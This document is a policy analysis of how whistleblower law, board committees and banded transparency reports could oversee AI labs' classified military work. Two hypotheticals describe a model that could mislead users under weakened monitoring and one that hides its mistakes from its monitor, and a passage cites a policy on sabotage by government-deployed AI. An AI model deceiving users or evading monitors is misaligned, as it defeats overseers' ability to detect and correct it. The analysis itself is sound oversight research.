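An employee would have a weak case for arguing that the bill overrides the government's nondisclosure agreement, even though the bill says that no "agreement" can waive its rights. The duty to protect secrets also comes from statutes and executive orders, and the bill protects only lawful acts. The safest course would be to give Congress an unclassified account and let cleared staff arrange a secure meeting for the classified details.

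The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Twenty-two groups had endorsed it in a letter described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons filed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by mid-October.

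*The Great American AI Act* (2026), the rival June discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. But it also protects the kinds of disclosures that federal employees may make under the general whistleblower law, including reports of substantial and specific dangers. That law protects some classified disclosures by federal employees to Congress, if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and the disclosure reveals no intelligence sources or methods. It is unclear whether a lab employee could rely on a rule written for agency staff. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), which summarises the later FRONTIER Act, mentions audits and incident reports but no whistleblower protection.

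| Law | Who is protected | For reporting what | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 intelligence act | Nobody, though intelligence staff and contractors may use it | An "urgent concern" | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees | None of its own |
| Section 3234 | Intelligence employees and contractors' staff | Breaches of law, mismanagement, waste, abuse, or a specific public danger | Intelligence and agency heads, inspectors general, intelligence committees | Review inside the executive branch |
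| Section 3341(j) | Clearance holders | Much the same | Agency heads, inspectors general, and Congress through the 1998 procedure | Internal appeal, then a panel that can recommend a remedy |
| Sections 4701 and 4712 | Contractors' staff, except on intelligence work | Much the same | Any member of Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, responsible managers and others | Reinstatement, back pay and a lawsuit |
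| SB 53 | Lab employees responsible for critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | California's attorney general, a federal authority, or responsible colleagues | Court orders, damages and legal fees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or a poor response to a specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or responsible colleagues | Reinstatement, double back pay and a lawsuit |
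| EU directive | Workers, contractors and some others | Breaches of listed EU laws | The employer, an authority, and sometimes the public | National remedies, with no exemption from secrecy law |

### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose a lab's model sorts reports and drafts plans for a military command on a Secret network. The command complains that the lab's monitor interrupts too much work, so the lab agrees to let it stop fewer tasks. A cleared alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what their developers intend, thinks the model could now mislead its users for weeks before anyone noticed. The contract allows the change, no law forbids it, and the details are classified.

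The researcher can first raise the danger with a cleared manager who works on the project. This is lawful, and the Pentagon contractor law protects it if the manager is responsible for dealing with misconduct and the researcher reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific. But the manager may have agreed to the change. The lab's head of safety may have no clearance, and the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires is probably on an ordinary company network, where the researcher cannot describe the problem. If only four employees work on the project, a report would not stay anonymous for long.

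If the lab's published safety framework promises a level of monitoring that the new setting does not meet, the lab may have violated SB 53. The researcher would then be reporting a violation and not just a danger, and any employee may report a violation, whether or not they are a "covered employee".

The Pentagon official who manages the contract can hear the classified details, but that official's command asked for the change. The Pentagon's inspector general is a better choice because the office accepts classified complaints and took no part in the decision. It can investigate and recommend a stronger monitor but cannot order one.

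Legal protection for the researcher would then depend on whether the danger counts as "substantial and specific". Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told *The Washington Post* that staff shortages were putting the public at risk. She said that two officers often patrolled one busy parkway instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department removed her, but in 2011 a federal employment board ruled that the law protected her warning and ordered the department to reinstate her. Her case helps the researcher because it also concerned a weakened safeguard. But Chambers could point to a rise in accidents, while the researcher has only a prediction. Harm to troops or foreign civilians also may not count as a danger to "public" safety.

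The researcher may also tell any member of Congress under the contractor law, but that law provides no secure procedure or timetable. The armed services committees have cleared staff who could take the complaint, if the researcher can find out how to reach them and the Pentagon does not dispute the staff's need to know. The 1998 procedure has a timetable, but it would apply only if the model was supporting an intelligence activity. In that case, the researcher would not have to show that a law was broken, since a "serious or flagrant problem" can be legal. The agency would probably reply that giving up some monitoring for speed is a policy choice, which the definition excludes.

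California's attorney general could not receive the classified details, and an unclassified summary would have to show a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The proposed federal bill is more likely to cover the danger because it includes threats to national security. But the researcher would have to show that the lab had responded inadequately, and the evidence of its response might be classified. No American law clearly protects a lab employee who gives classified information to the press.

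The inspector general is therefore the researcher's best option, and the researcher's protection would largely disappear if the same model served the NSA.

### How the channels have worked in practice

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence official used the 1998 procedure to complain that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate his political rival Joe Biden. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence. The director did not forward it to Congress within seven days. Justice Department lawyers had advised that it was not an urgent concern because the president's phone call was not an intelligence activity. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, and Congress received it on 25 September after public pressure. The House impeached Trump that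 December, and the Senate acquitted him.

The procedure worked in that the complaint reached Congress and the government never officially named the person who made it. But an agency head held it up for weeks, and it might never have reached Congress if Atkinson had not alerted the committees. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general the sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, which removes the legal argument used in 2019. The president can still dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's.

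Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, believed that the agency was wasting money on a surveillance programme called Trailblazer and had rejected a cheaper one with better privacy protections. He told his superiors and congressional investigators. He also cooperated with an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general, whose 2004 report criticised the NSA's handling of the programmes. Drake later contacted a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act. They dropped those charges the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received a year's probation.

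The government charged Drake over documents he had kept and what he told investigators, not for using the official channels. But his case shows that those channels may achieve little even when an inspector general agrees with much of a complaint, and why employees may fear that copies they keep as evidence will be used against them.

Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, said he had no proper channel for reporting concerns when he leaked documents in 2013. He said he had raised them with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA released only one email, in which he asked which legal authorities took precedence. A House committee argued in 2016 that he could have gone to an inspector general or Congress.

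Each side is partly right. Contractors' staff could use the 1998 procedure, but Obama's 2012 directive did not protect them from being fired, and they got the clearest protection only in 2018. A larger difficulty was that the executive branch, the intelligence committees and a secret court had all approved the bulk collection of phone records. An official complaint would have gone to people who already knew of the programme and thought it lawful, though a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that it was not. The hypothetical researcher would face the same difficulty if the official who receives the complaint has already accepted the weaker monitor. This does not justify taking everything Snowden took, much of which had nothing to do with Americans' phone records.

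The available data on reprisals are discouraging but old. According to an unpublished government review that the Daily Beast described in 2018, six intelligence agencies had handled 190 complaints of reprisal and ruled for the whistleblower in only one, which took 742 days. Many complaints were probably weak, and some employees wrongly blame a poor performance review on something they reported earlier. But one in 190 is low enough that an employee could reasonably doubt that the agencies judged the complaints fairly.

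### Possible repairs

The simplest change to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be to name inspectors general and cleared staff of the armed services and intelligence committees as people who may receive classified reports. The act could also protect an employee who reasonably believed that a disclosure to one of them was lawful. Those offices already handle secrets, and an employee who knows where to go has less reason to approach an uncleared official or a journalist. These are reasons to make the change even if security officials object that every new recipient is another possible leak.

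*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) recommends deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond" because they would make employees prove both that there was a danger and that the company responded poorly to it. A company could then defend a reprisal by pointing to almost any action it had taken. The wording has some merit because it encourages employees to give the company a chance to fix the problem first. A requirement to report internally where practical would do that more clearly, though it would need an exception for cases like the researcher's, in which the only cleared manager approved the change.

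Gitau and colleagues would also cover outside evaluators, and would protect public warnings when the official channels fail or the danger is imminent, but not if the warning discloses classified information. Without this exception the bill would probably have no chance of passing, and one employee's judgement is a poor basis for publishing military secrets. But the exception would leave people who work on classified systems without a last resort, so they depend on the official channels more than anyone else.

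Congress could also let employees of intelligence contractors sue, as employees of other Pentagon contractors can. The main objection is that a trial might expose secrets, or that the government would end the case by claiming it could not defend itself without revealing them. A specialised panel with cleared judges would reduce both problems. It could award money and order reinstatement to an unclassified job without deciding who should hold a clearance, which would avoid most of the constitutional dispute behind *Egan*.

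Whistleblowers would carry less of the burden if Congress learned more from other sources. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from the office of Sen. Mark Kelly, describes five amendments to the 2027 intelligence bill that would show Congress how the agencies use AI, including in decisions that could kill people. The Senate intelligence committee has approved the bill. Routine reports would give the committees enough background to understand a complaint, but Congress would still need insiders who know when a report is wrong.

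AI labs could promise that anyone whose clearance the government suspends after a safety report will keep their pay and equity and move to unclassified work. Most defence contractors have little to offer an employee who loses a clearance, but AI labs do much of their work on unclassified commercial products. Labs would have to make an exception for employees who had actually mishandled secrets, and the Pentagon might resent the promise. It would still remove much of the financial threat of losing a clearance, without any change in the law.

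## Can a board or safety team oversee a project it may not be told about?

An employee's warning helps only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have bodies that are supposed to have that power, and cite them as evidence that they can restrain themselves. But US security rules allow a company to do classified work that most of its directors don't know about. The labs' safety bodies would still have some authority over such work, mainly because they oversee the ordinary models it is built on. None of the three labs appears to have explained publicly how its safety body would use that authority.

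### Which managers must hold a clearance

The Code of Federal Regulations requires three officials at a contractor doing classified work to have clearances as high as the company's own. The senior management official must "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations" and cannot delegate that responsibility. The facility security officer supervises the protection of secrets, and a third official runs a programme to detect insiders who might leak or steal them. One person may hold more than one of these posts. Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, so at least one of its senior managers must normally have a Top Secret clearance, though the public record does not appear to identify that person.

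The company must also list anyone else who can influence its management or its classified contracts, which usually includes directors. The government either requires each of them to have a clearance or lets the company exclude them from classified information. To exclude someone, the board passes a formal resolution, in set wording, declaring that the person will have no access and "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" the company's policies or practices on classified contracts. A board can also exclude someone only from higher levels, so a director with a Secret clearance might be barred from Top Secret work.

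This declaration is awkward for a safety committee, because a director who can hold back a model can delay a classified contract, and an official might well call that an adverse effect. The lab could reply that the rule covers people who might endanger secrets or sabotage the work, and that delaying an unsafe model does neither. No public ruling appears to settle this. But a lab that excluded its safety committee would be telling the government that the members have no harmful influence over classified contracts, while telling the public that they can stop a release.

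OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the government assesses a parent and its subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent also needs a clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. Nothing public shows whether the Foundation has one.

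### When the owner is foreign

Stricter rules apply to a company under foreign ownership, control or influence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines this as a foreign interest's power to direct or decide company matters in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. The government can require such a company to adopt one of several arrangements.

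| Arrangement | Typical situation | Effect on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign investor has no right to a board seat | The board certifies that the investor will get no classified information |
| Security control agreement | The investor may appoint a director but does not control the company | At least one cleared US citizen joins as an outside director |
| Special security agreement | The investor effectively controls the company | The investor keeps a voice but cannot have a majority of the seats |
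| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The company must operate independently of its foreign owner | Cleared US citizens, approved by the government, vote the owner's shares and sit on the board |

*Mitigation Agreements*, a guide by the Pentagon's industrial security agency (DCSA), gives the example of a Danish corporation that owns 25% of a company's voting stock and can appoint a director. A security control agreement would suit that case and would not limit the company's access to classified information. Under a special security agreement, by contrast, the government may first have to find that giving the company Top Secret or compartmented information is consistent with the national interest.

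All of these arrangements except the simple resolution require a government security committee, a permanent board committee of directors with security clearances. It ensures that the company protects classified information and investigates violations. The outside directors and proxy holders on it must have had no earlier involvement with the company.

No leading US lab is publicly known to operate under such an agreement. Foreign investors hold stakes in these labs, including Japan's SoftBank in OpenAI, but a stake is not enough to require an agreement without the power to direct or decide company matters. If a lab did come under one, its government security committee might know about classified models that its AI safety committee did not. The security committee's job would be to keep the secrets, and it would have no duty to ask whether the models were safe.

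### Projects that even cleared directors cannot see

The agency in charge of a compartmented programme decides who has access to it, so a company can propose a director for access but cannot grant it. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the company to accept the programme's security measures before negotiations about taking part can begin. A board may therefore have to agree to the secrecy before any of its members knows what the project is.

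Some programmes are "unacknowledged", meaning that even their existence is classified. A director on the access list of such a programme could not tell the rest of the board that it existed.

### What directors owe

Anthropic and the company that OpenAI's Foundation controls are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty to oversee serious risks. The court that described this "Caremark duty" in *In re Caremark* (1996) said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), they are liable if they utterly fail to set one up, or if they have one and consciously ignore it.

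Plaintiffs rarely win these cases, but courts have allowed several to proceed where the neglected risk was central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety. Two years later a Delaware court let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

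By analogy, an AI lab's board should have some system for learning about severe risks from its models, including models on classified networks. Secrecy can keep directors from knowing the details, but the board should still have someone with a security clearance to monitor those details on its behalf.

The duty is weaker when the dangerous conduct is legal. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers, partly because the directors had not let the company break any law. California's SB 53 may help shareholders because it requires large labs to follow their safety frameworks. A board that never asked whether classified models complied would look more like Blue Bell's than SolarWinds', unless a federal contract had removed that requirement. Shareholders would still struggle to prove neglect,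 because they usually rely on board minutes, and the government could keep classified minutes out of court.

Defence contractors have for decades assigned oversight of classified work to a few directors. Lockheed Martin's board has had a Classified Business and Security Committee of outside directors with security clearances. Delaware law lets the other directors rely in good faith on such a committee's report, even if it contains little more than a conclusion.

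But a board committee that reviews classified work may not be responsible for safety. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's board had a Special Programs Committee that reviewed classified projects, but no committee responsible for the safety of the company's aircraft. The board created one in August 2019, after both crashes.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee has the clearest power to stop a release. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its four members, and it could only make recommendations (OpenAI 2024). That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee without Altman, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Together with the full board, it gained the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general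 said the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release.

Outsiders cannot tell how the committee uses this power. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases" but would not say whether it had done so, because its proceedings are confidential. The power may also change. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public.

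One member, the retired general Paul Nakasone, led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, posts that require the highest clearances. OpenAI has not said whether he still holds one. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and senior adviser at CAISI, where he has worked on models' national security capabilities. At CAISI he recuses himself from all OpenAI matters and from model evaluations. Nothing public shows whether he has a clearance. Even if he has one for his government work, it would not give him a need to know about an OpenAI contract.

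The Foundation says the committee's remit is safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", which, read literally, includes classified models. But OpenAI's public descriptions of the committee do not mention classified work, and the company does not appear to have said whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon agreement of February 2026.

### Anthropic's trust and its responsible scaling officer

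Anthropic divides this oversight among several people. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot stop a release directly, and its main power is over the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, says the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees need no classified information to do this, so they could replace those directors if they suspected that the board was neglecting its oversight of secret work.

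In practice the Trust's control is less secure. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a blog post by loops (2026), counted three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders in October, with one of the Trust's seats vacant and the chief executive able to break a tie. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public. Once shares go on sale, the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, though not in the election of the Trust's directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

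The Trust also has some say over the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires both the Trust and the board to approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other labs already create. It is unclear whether the policy covers a model used only by a classified customer, so this right might never apply to one. The Trust also might not learn of a secret contract in any other way. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust is entitled to advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the business. But managers might sign a classified contract without any such action.

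The Trust's right to demand an outside review may be more useful than the automatic review of heavily redacted reports, because the automatic review depends on the policy's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that in November 2026 Anthropic decided it had met that threshold because of the models it expects to build, but judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. The automatic review may therefore not apply yet, but the Trust can already demand an outside review.

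The responsible scaling officer is closer to the contracts, because the officer approves relevant deployment decisions and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. A classified contract could hardly be consistent with the policy if the officer was not allowed to read it, but Anthropic does not require the officer to have a security clearance and has not said whether the current officer has one. Like the chief executive, the officer is part of the management that the board and the Trust are supposed to check.

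Anthropic appointed Richard Fontaine as a trustee for his background in national security, including work at the State Department and the National Security Council. Chris Liddell, one of the Trust's directors, was a White House deputy chief of staff. Both men probably held security clearances in those jobs, but it is not public whether either has one now.

The policy does not explain who oversees work that Anthropic redacts from its reports for national security reasons. It does predict that AI systems "deployed within government" may one day be at risk of carrying out sabotage, so Anthropic has at least recognised that classified networks may need this oversight.

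### Google DeepMind's review councils

Google DeepMind has disclosed the least. It has two councils made up of insiders: the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council, which considers extreme risks from very capable models. Under the February 2025 version of its safety framework, a corporate governance body, such as one of these councils, had to judge the case for a model's safety adequate before a model that reached a critical capability level could go on general release.

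Google has not published full membership lists for the councils or said whether any member has a clearance. DeepMind is based in London and US clearances ordinarily go only to US citizens, so some senior staff probably could not get one. The framework contains no known provision for classified work, and Google does not appear to have said whether either council reviewed its Pentagon contract.

| Body | Power over a release | Known security background | Published rule on reviewing classified work |
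|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can delay or halt it | Nakasone formerly led the NSA; Christiano advises CAISI | None known |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Indirect, through directors, some approvals and outside reviews | Fontaine worked at the State Department and the National Security Council | None, beyond rules on redaction |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Approves relevant deployments and reviews major contracts | Not public | None, beyond rules on redaction |
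| Google DeepMind's councils | Review the safety case before general release | Not public | None known |

The meaning of "release" is unclear for all three labs. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the "general release" of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. That pause may not stop the company from delivering a new model to one government customer. A lab could define a release as any delivery of a model outside the company, which would remove the ambiguity without revealing anything secret.

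### A delivery that only one member may know about

Suppose a lab has a five-member safety committee that can delay any release. The lab adapts its newest model for a compartmented programme that only one committee member, a former intelligence official, may enter. Tests inside the programme show that the adapted model often hides its mistakes from the software that monitors it. The lab plans to deliver the model in two weeks.

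The cleared member can read the results, question the engineers, raise objections with the lab's cleared executives and the agency's programme manager, or go to an inspector general. But the committee acts by majority vote, and the member cannot tell the other four what the vote would be about. If the programme is unacknowledged, the member cannot even ask for a meeting about it.

The other four still have some authority, but only over unclassified matters. They can withhold the base model from all customers until it passes their own tests, although these may miss a fault that the adaptation introduces. They can also set conditions for every delivery, such as a minimum standard of monitoring, and require a cleared executive to confirm that each delivery met them. The agency would have to agree that a simple yes or no reveals nothing classified. As a last resort, the full board can refuse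 to provide staff and computing power for work that nobody on the committee can approve.

Timing limits all of these powers. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, so a vote after delivery might achieve nothing. The contract may also require the lab to deliver on time. A sudden vote to stop one model, just after the committee's only cleared member had looked worried, could reveal something about the programme. Conditions that apply to every delivery avoid that problem because the committee adopts them before any particular project arises.

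### Three ways to keep the committee's power

The most useful change would be a cleared safety subcommittee with its own power to stop a delivery. Delaware law lets a board delegate such decisions, and federal officials already accept cleared subgroups of a board, such as the government security committees. The subcommittee should have at least two members, so that they can discuss problems and no one has to decide alone. One should be a technical specialist, since former officials may be inclined to trust their old agencies and may not know how to judge a model's test results. The members would also need cleared staff.

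The agency could still refuse these directors access to a compartmented programme. The lab therefore needs to settle their access in the contract, before it spends money on the project and while it can still withdraw.

The lab therefore needs a second rule, which is to accept no project that the subcommittee cannot review. A board can adopt and publish this rule without the government's permission. The senior management official could enforce it, because that official must know about the facility's classified operations. The lab would have to turn down some work, perhaps including work that is secret for good reasons, and a less careful competitor might take it. The Pentagon might also see the rule as another attempt by a supplier to gain a veto. But declining a contract does not interfere with any military operation, and commanders would remain free to use whatever the lab did agree to supply.

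A lab that will not accept that drawback could let directors without clearance stop work without learning what it involves. Directors already sometimes act on limited facts about secret projects. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on an unidentified classified aeronautics programme, and directors can question a loss of that size without knowing what an aircraft does. A safety committee could similarly stop a delivery because a required test had not taken place or because the cleared reviewers disagreed.

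A committee with uncleared directors would judge close cases poorly. If it had to decide each time whether to intervene, it would probably defer to the few people who knew the facts. A better approach would be an automatic rule that no model leaves the company until the cleared reviewers confirm in writing that it has met the committee's conditions. The uncleared directors would then vote only on requests for exceptions, which they could refuse without being told what the project was.

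## Could labs report their classified work in numerical ranges?

The public could learn something about secret projects from numbers alone, just as directors without clearances can act on a yes or no. A lab might publish roughly how many models it has on classified networks, or how often a customer had it weaken a safeguard, without describing the models or the safeguards. Since 2014, US technology companies have reported secret surveillance demands in ranges, such as 0–249, instead of exact numbers. This is called banded reporting. AI labs' counts are far smaller, so the same ranges would reveal almost nothing about them, but labs could adapt the method.

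### How technology companies won the right to publish ranges

The US government has two main ways to demand customer data from a technology company in secret. The FBI can send a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval and covers records such as subscriber and billing information but not the content of messages. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government can also obtain content, often with an order from a secret court. The company usually cannot disclose either kind of demand.

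In June 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks suggested that large companies were handing over data on a huge scale. Google asked the government on 11 June for permission to publish totals and petitioned the surveillance court a week later, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Yahoo, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Facebook filed similar motions.

That summer the government offered companies two poor choices. They could publish one total, in bands of 1,000, that combined secret demands with ordinary criminal ones, or they could publish exact figures for criminal demands and a band for national security letters, but nothing about FISA. On 27 January 2014 the Justice Department (2014) settled with the five companies on better terms. They could report national security letters and FISA orders separately in bands of 1,000, or all secret demands together in bands of 250. Officials had treated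 such totals as classified, so the Director of National Intelligence declassified them the same day.

Congress put the arrangement into law in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 and added narrower bands. Under the U.S. Code's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders*, a company may choose one of four formats:

| Width of band | Published | What the company counts | Age of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
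| 1,000 | Every six months | Letters, FISA demands for content and other FISA orders, each separately | Letters from the past 180 days; FISA demands from a 180-day period that ended at least 180 days ago |
| 500 | Every six months | The same, in slightly less detail | The same |
| 250 | Every six months | All secret demands together | The past 180 days |
| 100 | Every year | All secret demands together | A one-year period that ended at least a year ago |

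In each format the company also reports how many accounts or other identifiers the demands targeted. To report in narrower bands, it generally has to merge its categories or wait longer.

The two most detailed formats have an extra delay for new products. A company must leave its first FISA order for a product out of its figures for 540 days, because including it sooner might reveal that the government had begun collecting data from the product. The 2014 letter had set this delay at two years. The government and a company can also agree on a different format or timetable.

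### What the ranges reveal

Apple's reports show how informative a range can be when the numbers are large. For several years the company used bands of 250:

| Period | Secret demands | Accounts affected |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2015 | 1,250–1,499 | 1,000–1,249 |
| January–June 2016 | 2,750–2,999 | 2,000–2,249 |
| July–December 2016 | 5,750–5,999 | 4,750–4,999 |
| January–June 2017 | 13,250–13,499 | 9,000–9,249 |
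| July–December 2017 | 16,000–16,249 | 8,000–8,249 |

Apple received more than four times as many demands in the first half of 2017 as it had a year earlier. In the next six months, demands rose again while the number of accounts fell, so the average went from about one and a half demands per account to about two. Readers had good reason to ask why, but they could not tell from the figures because the reporting format combines national security letters with FISA orders.

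Readers learn almost nothing from the same format when a company receives few demands. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, published its first figures in January 2014. In *Cloudflare Transparency Report on National Security Orders*, Carter (2014) gave the total as 0–249 and promised that the company would challenge any national security letter in court. The FBI had already sent Cloudflare such a letter in February 2013. The company challenged it and the FBI withdrew it that July, but Cloudflare could not reveal this until December 2016.

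Meanwhile, a congressional staffer told Kenneth Carter, the Cloudflare lawyer who had written the report, that the law did not allow the FBI to send such a letter to a company like his, and read the statute aloud to him. Carter knew this was wrong but could not say so.

The lowest band in every format starts at zero, so 0–249 could mean no demands or 200. A company that has never received a secret demand can say so, because it has no duty of silence. After the first demand, it generally cannot report zero, even for a period in which it received none.

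### Twitter's attempt to publish more

In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish either exact numbers, including any zeros, or narrower ranges that started at one. The ranges would be 1–99 for national security letters and FISA orders separately, or 1–24 for both together. The FBI replied that these figures were classified. Twitter could tell users that surveillance affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of them, but it could not give the percentage.

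Twitter sued over the FBI's limits, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld them under a very demanding constitutional test in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023). The court accepted an FBI official's argument that finer figures would show when surveillance of a platform rose or fell, what type of data the government collected there, and whether it had used a particular power at all. If Twitter published such figures, other companies would do the same, and an adversary could compare them to find the safest service. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

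Much of the evidence was classified, and the government refused to show it to Twitter's outside lawyer even though he had passed a background check, because helping a private company sue did not give him a need to know. EFF called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference". The criticism has some merit, since nobody on Twitter's side could test the most important evidence. But the FBI's basic concern is believable, because a spy who saw a published zero would learn that nobody had been demanding data from that service.

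A lab that sued to publish exact figures about classified work would probably lose too. Unlike Twitter, which had not asked for the FBI's demands, a lab chooses to sign a classified contract, and its staff agree in writing to keep the secrets. The Ninth Circuit, in considering which procedures the government had to follow, treated restrictions on sharing information a company receives through a confidential government process as less dangerous than ordinary censorship. The lab's best argument would be about facts it knows independently, such as how many safety researchers it assigns to government work.

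### Warrant canaries

Some companies have tried to get around these limits with a "warrant canary", a regularly published statement that the company has never received a certain kind of secret demand. The company drops the statement when it stops being true. Reddit's transparency report for 2014 included one, but its report for 2015 did not. The chief executive, Steve Huffman, said he had been advised not to comment either way.

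Readers reasonably guessed that Reddit had received a demand, but a canary can also disappear for more ordinary reasons. In 2013 Apple wrote that it had never received an order under one section of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. Apple left that statement out of later reports. It may have received such an order, or its lawyers may have decided that the January 2014 rules no longer allowed such a specific statement. No US court appears to have decided whether removing a canary violates a duty of silence.

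An AI lab could publish a canary, a statement such as "no government customer has asked us to weaken a safeguard" that it would remove if it received such a request. Removing the statement would signal only the first request. It could also expose employees to prosecution if that request was classified and the government argued that they had deliberately revealed it. Ranges that the government approves in advance would be safer, and they could show changes from year to year.

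### What defence contractors tell investors

Defence contractors publish the share of their business that is classified. Northrop Grumman, which builds the B-21 bomber, calls its classified programmes "restricted". Its *2025 Annual Report* shows that they make up about 45% of its space division, 40% of aeronautics, 30% of mission systems (such as radar and cyber tools) and less than 5% of defence systems. Its *Segments Disclosure* lists aeronautics sales of almost $13 billion, so the division's restricted work was worth about $5.2 billion. Investors can see how much the company depends on secret work, but they cannot work out how many programmes there are or what they do.

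Securities law also makes some omissions visible. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* bars companies from including classified information in the documents they file to sell shares. A company that omits such information must file a statement from a government agency that the information is classified or that its status is still being decided. A matching rule covers later filings, such as annual reports. The first rule already applies to Anthropic, which filed to sell shares in October 2026.

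California's SB 53 is weaker on this point because it lets a lab redact on its own judgement. A rule like the securities one would at least require an agency to confirm that the missing facts were classified.

Revenue would be a poor measure of a lab's classified work. For a lab with $40 billion in annual sales, a $200 million contract would be only 0.5% of that, yet it could put a model on some of the Pentagon's most sensitive networks. The public would learn more from counts of models and safeguards.

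### A version for AI labs

Part of this idea is already in the House's draft of the 2027 defence bill, which would give Congress a yearly unclassified count of AI incidents across the Pentagon. The draft does not require separate figures for each lab. A lab's own report could cover five things:

- classified contracts
- models deployed under those contracts
- safety staff with clearances
- safeguards weakened or removed at a customer's request
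- incidents, under whatever definition the government adopts

The report would need to define precisely what it counts. A lab should count each safeguard changed on each model separately. Otherwise, it could weaken ten safeguards in one contract amendment and report one change. "Safety staff" should mean people who mainly test or monitor models, so that a lab could not inflate the figure by including engineers who install software.

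Labs also need much narrower bands than Apple did, and for most of these counts the lowest band doesn't have to include zero. The lowest surveillance bands include zero to hide whether the government is watching a service at all. But the Pentagon has announced which companies supply AI to its classified networks, so the public already knows that each of them has at least one agreement.

Suppose a lab reports in bands of five, gives zero its own category, and publishes each year's figures a year late. The numbers below are invented. The true figures, which the public would not see, are in brackets.

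| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified contracts | 1–5 (3) | 6–10 (7) | 6–10 (9) |
| Models deployed | 1–5 (2) | 1–5 (5) | 6–10 (8) |
| Cleared safety staff | 11–15 (12) | 11–15 (13) | 11–15 (11) |
| Safeguards weakened on request | 0 (0) | 1–5 (4) | 11–15 (14) |
| Incidents | 1–5 (2) | 1–5 (1) | 0 (0) |

A reader could tell that the lab weakened at least six more safeguards in the third year than in the second. The figures would not show whether the changes were dangerous, but a journalist or a congressional committee would know what to ask about.

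The staffing figures are harder to interpret. In the first year the lab had between 2.2 and 15 cleared safety staff for each model, and in the third year between 1.1 and 2.5. Because these ranges overlap slightly, a reader could not prove that staffing per model had fallen, only that it probably had. In fact it fell from six to about 1.4. The lab could make this clearer by also publishing a range for the number of staff per model.

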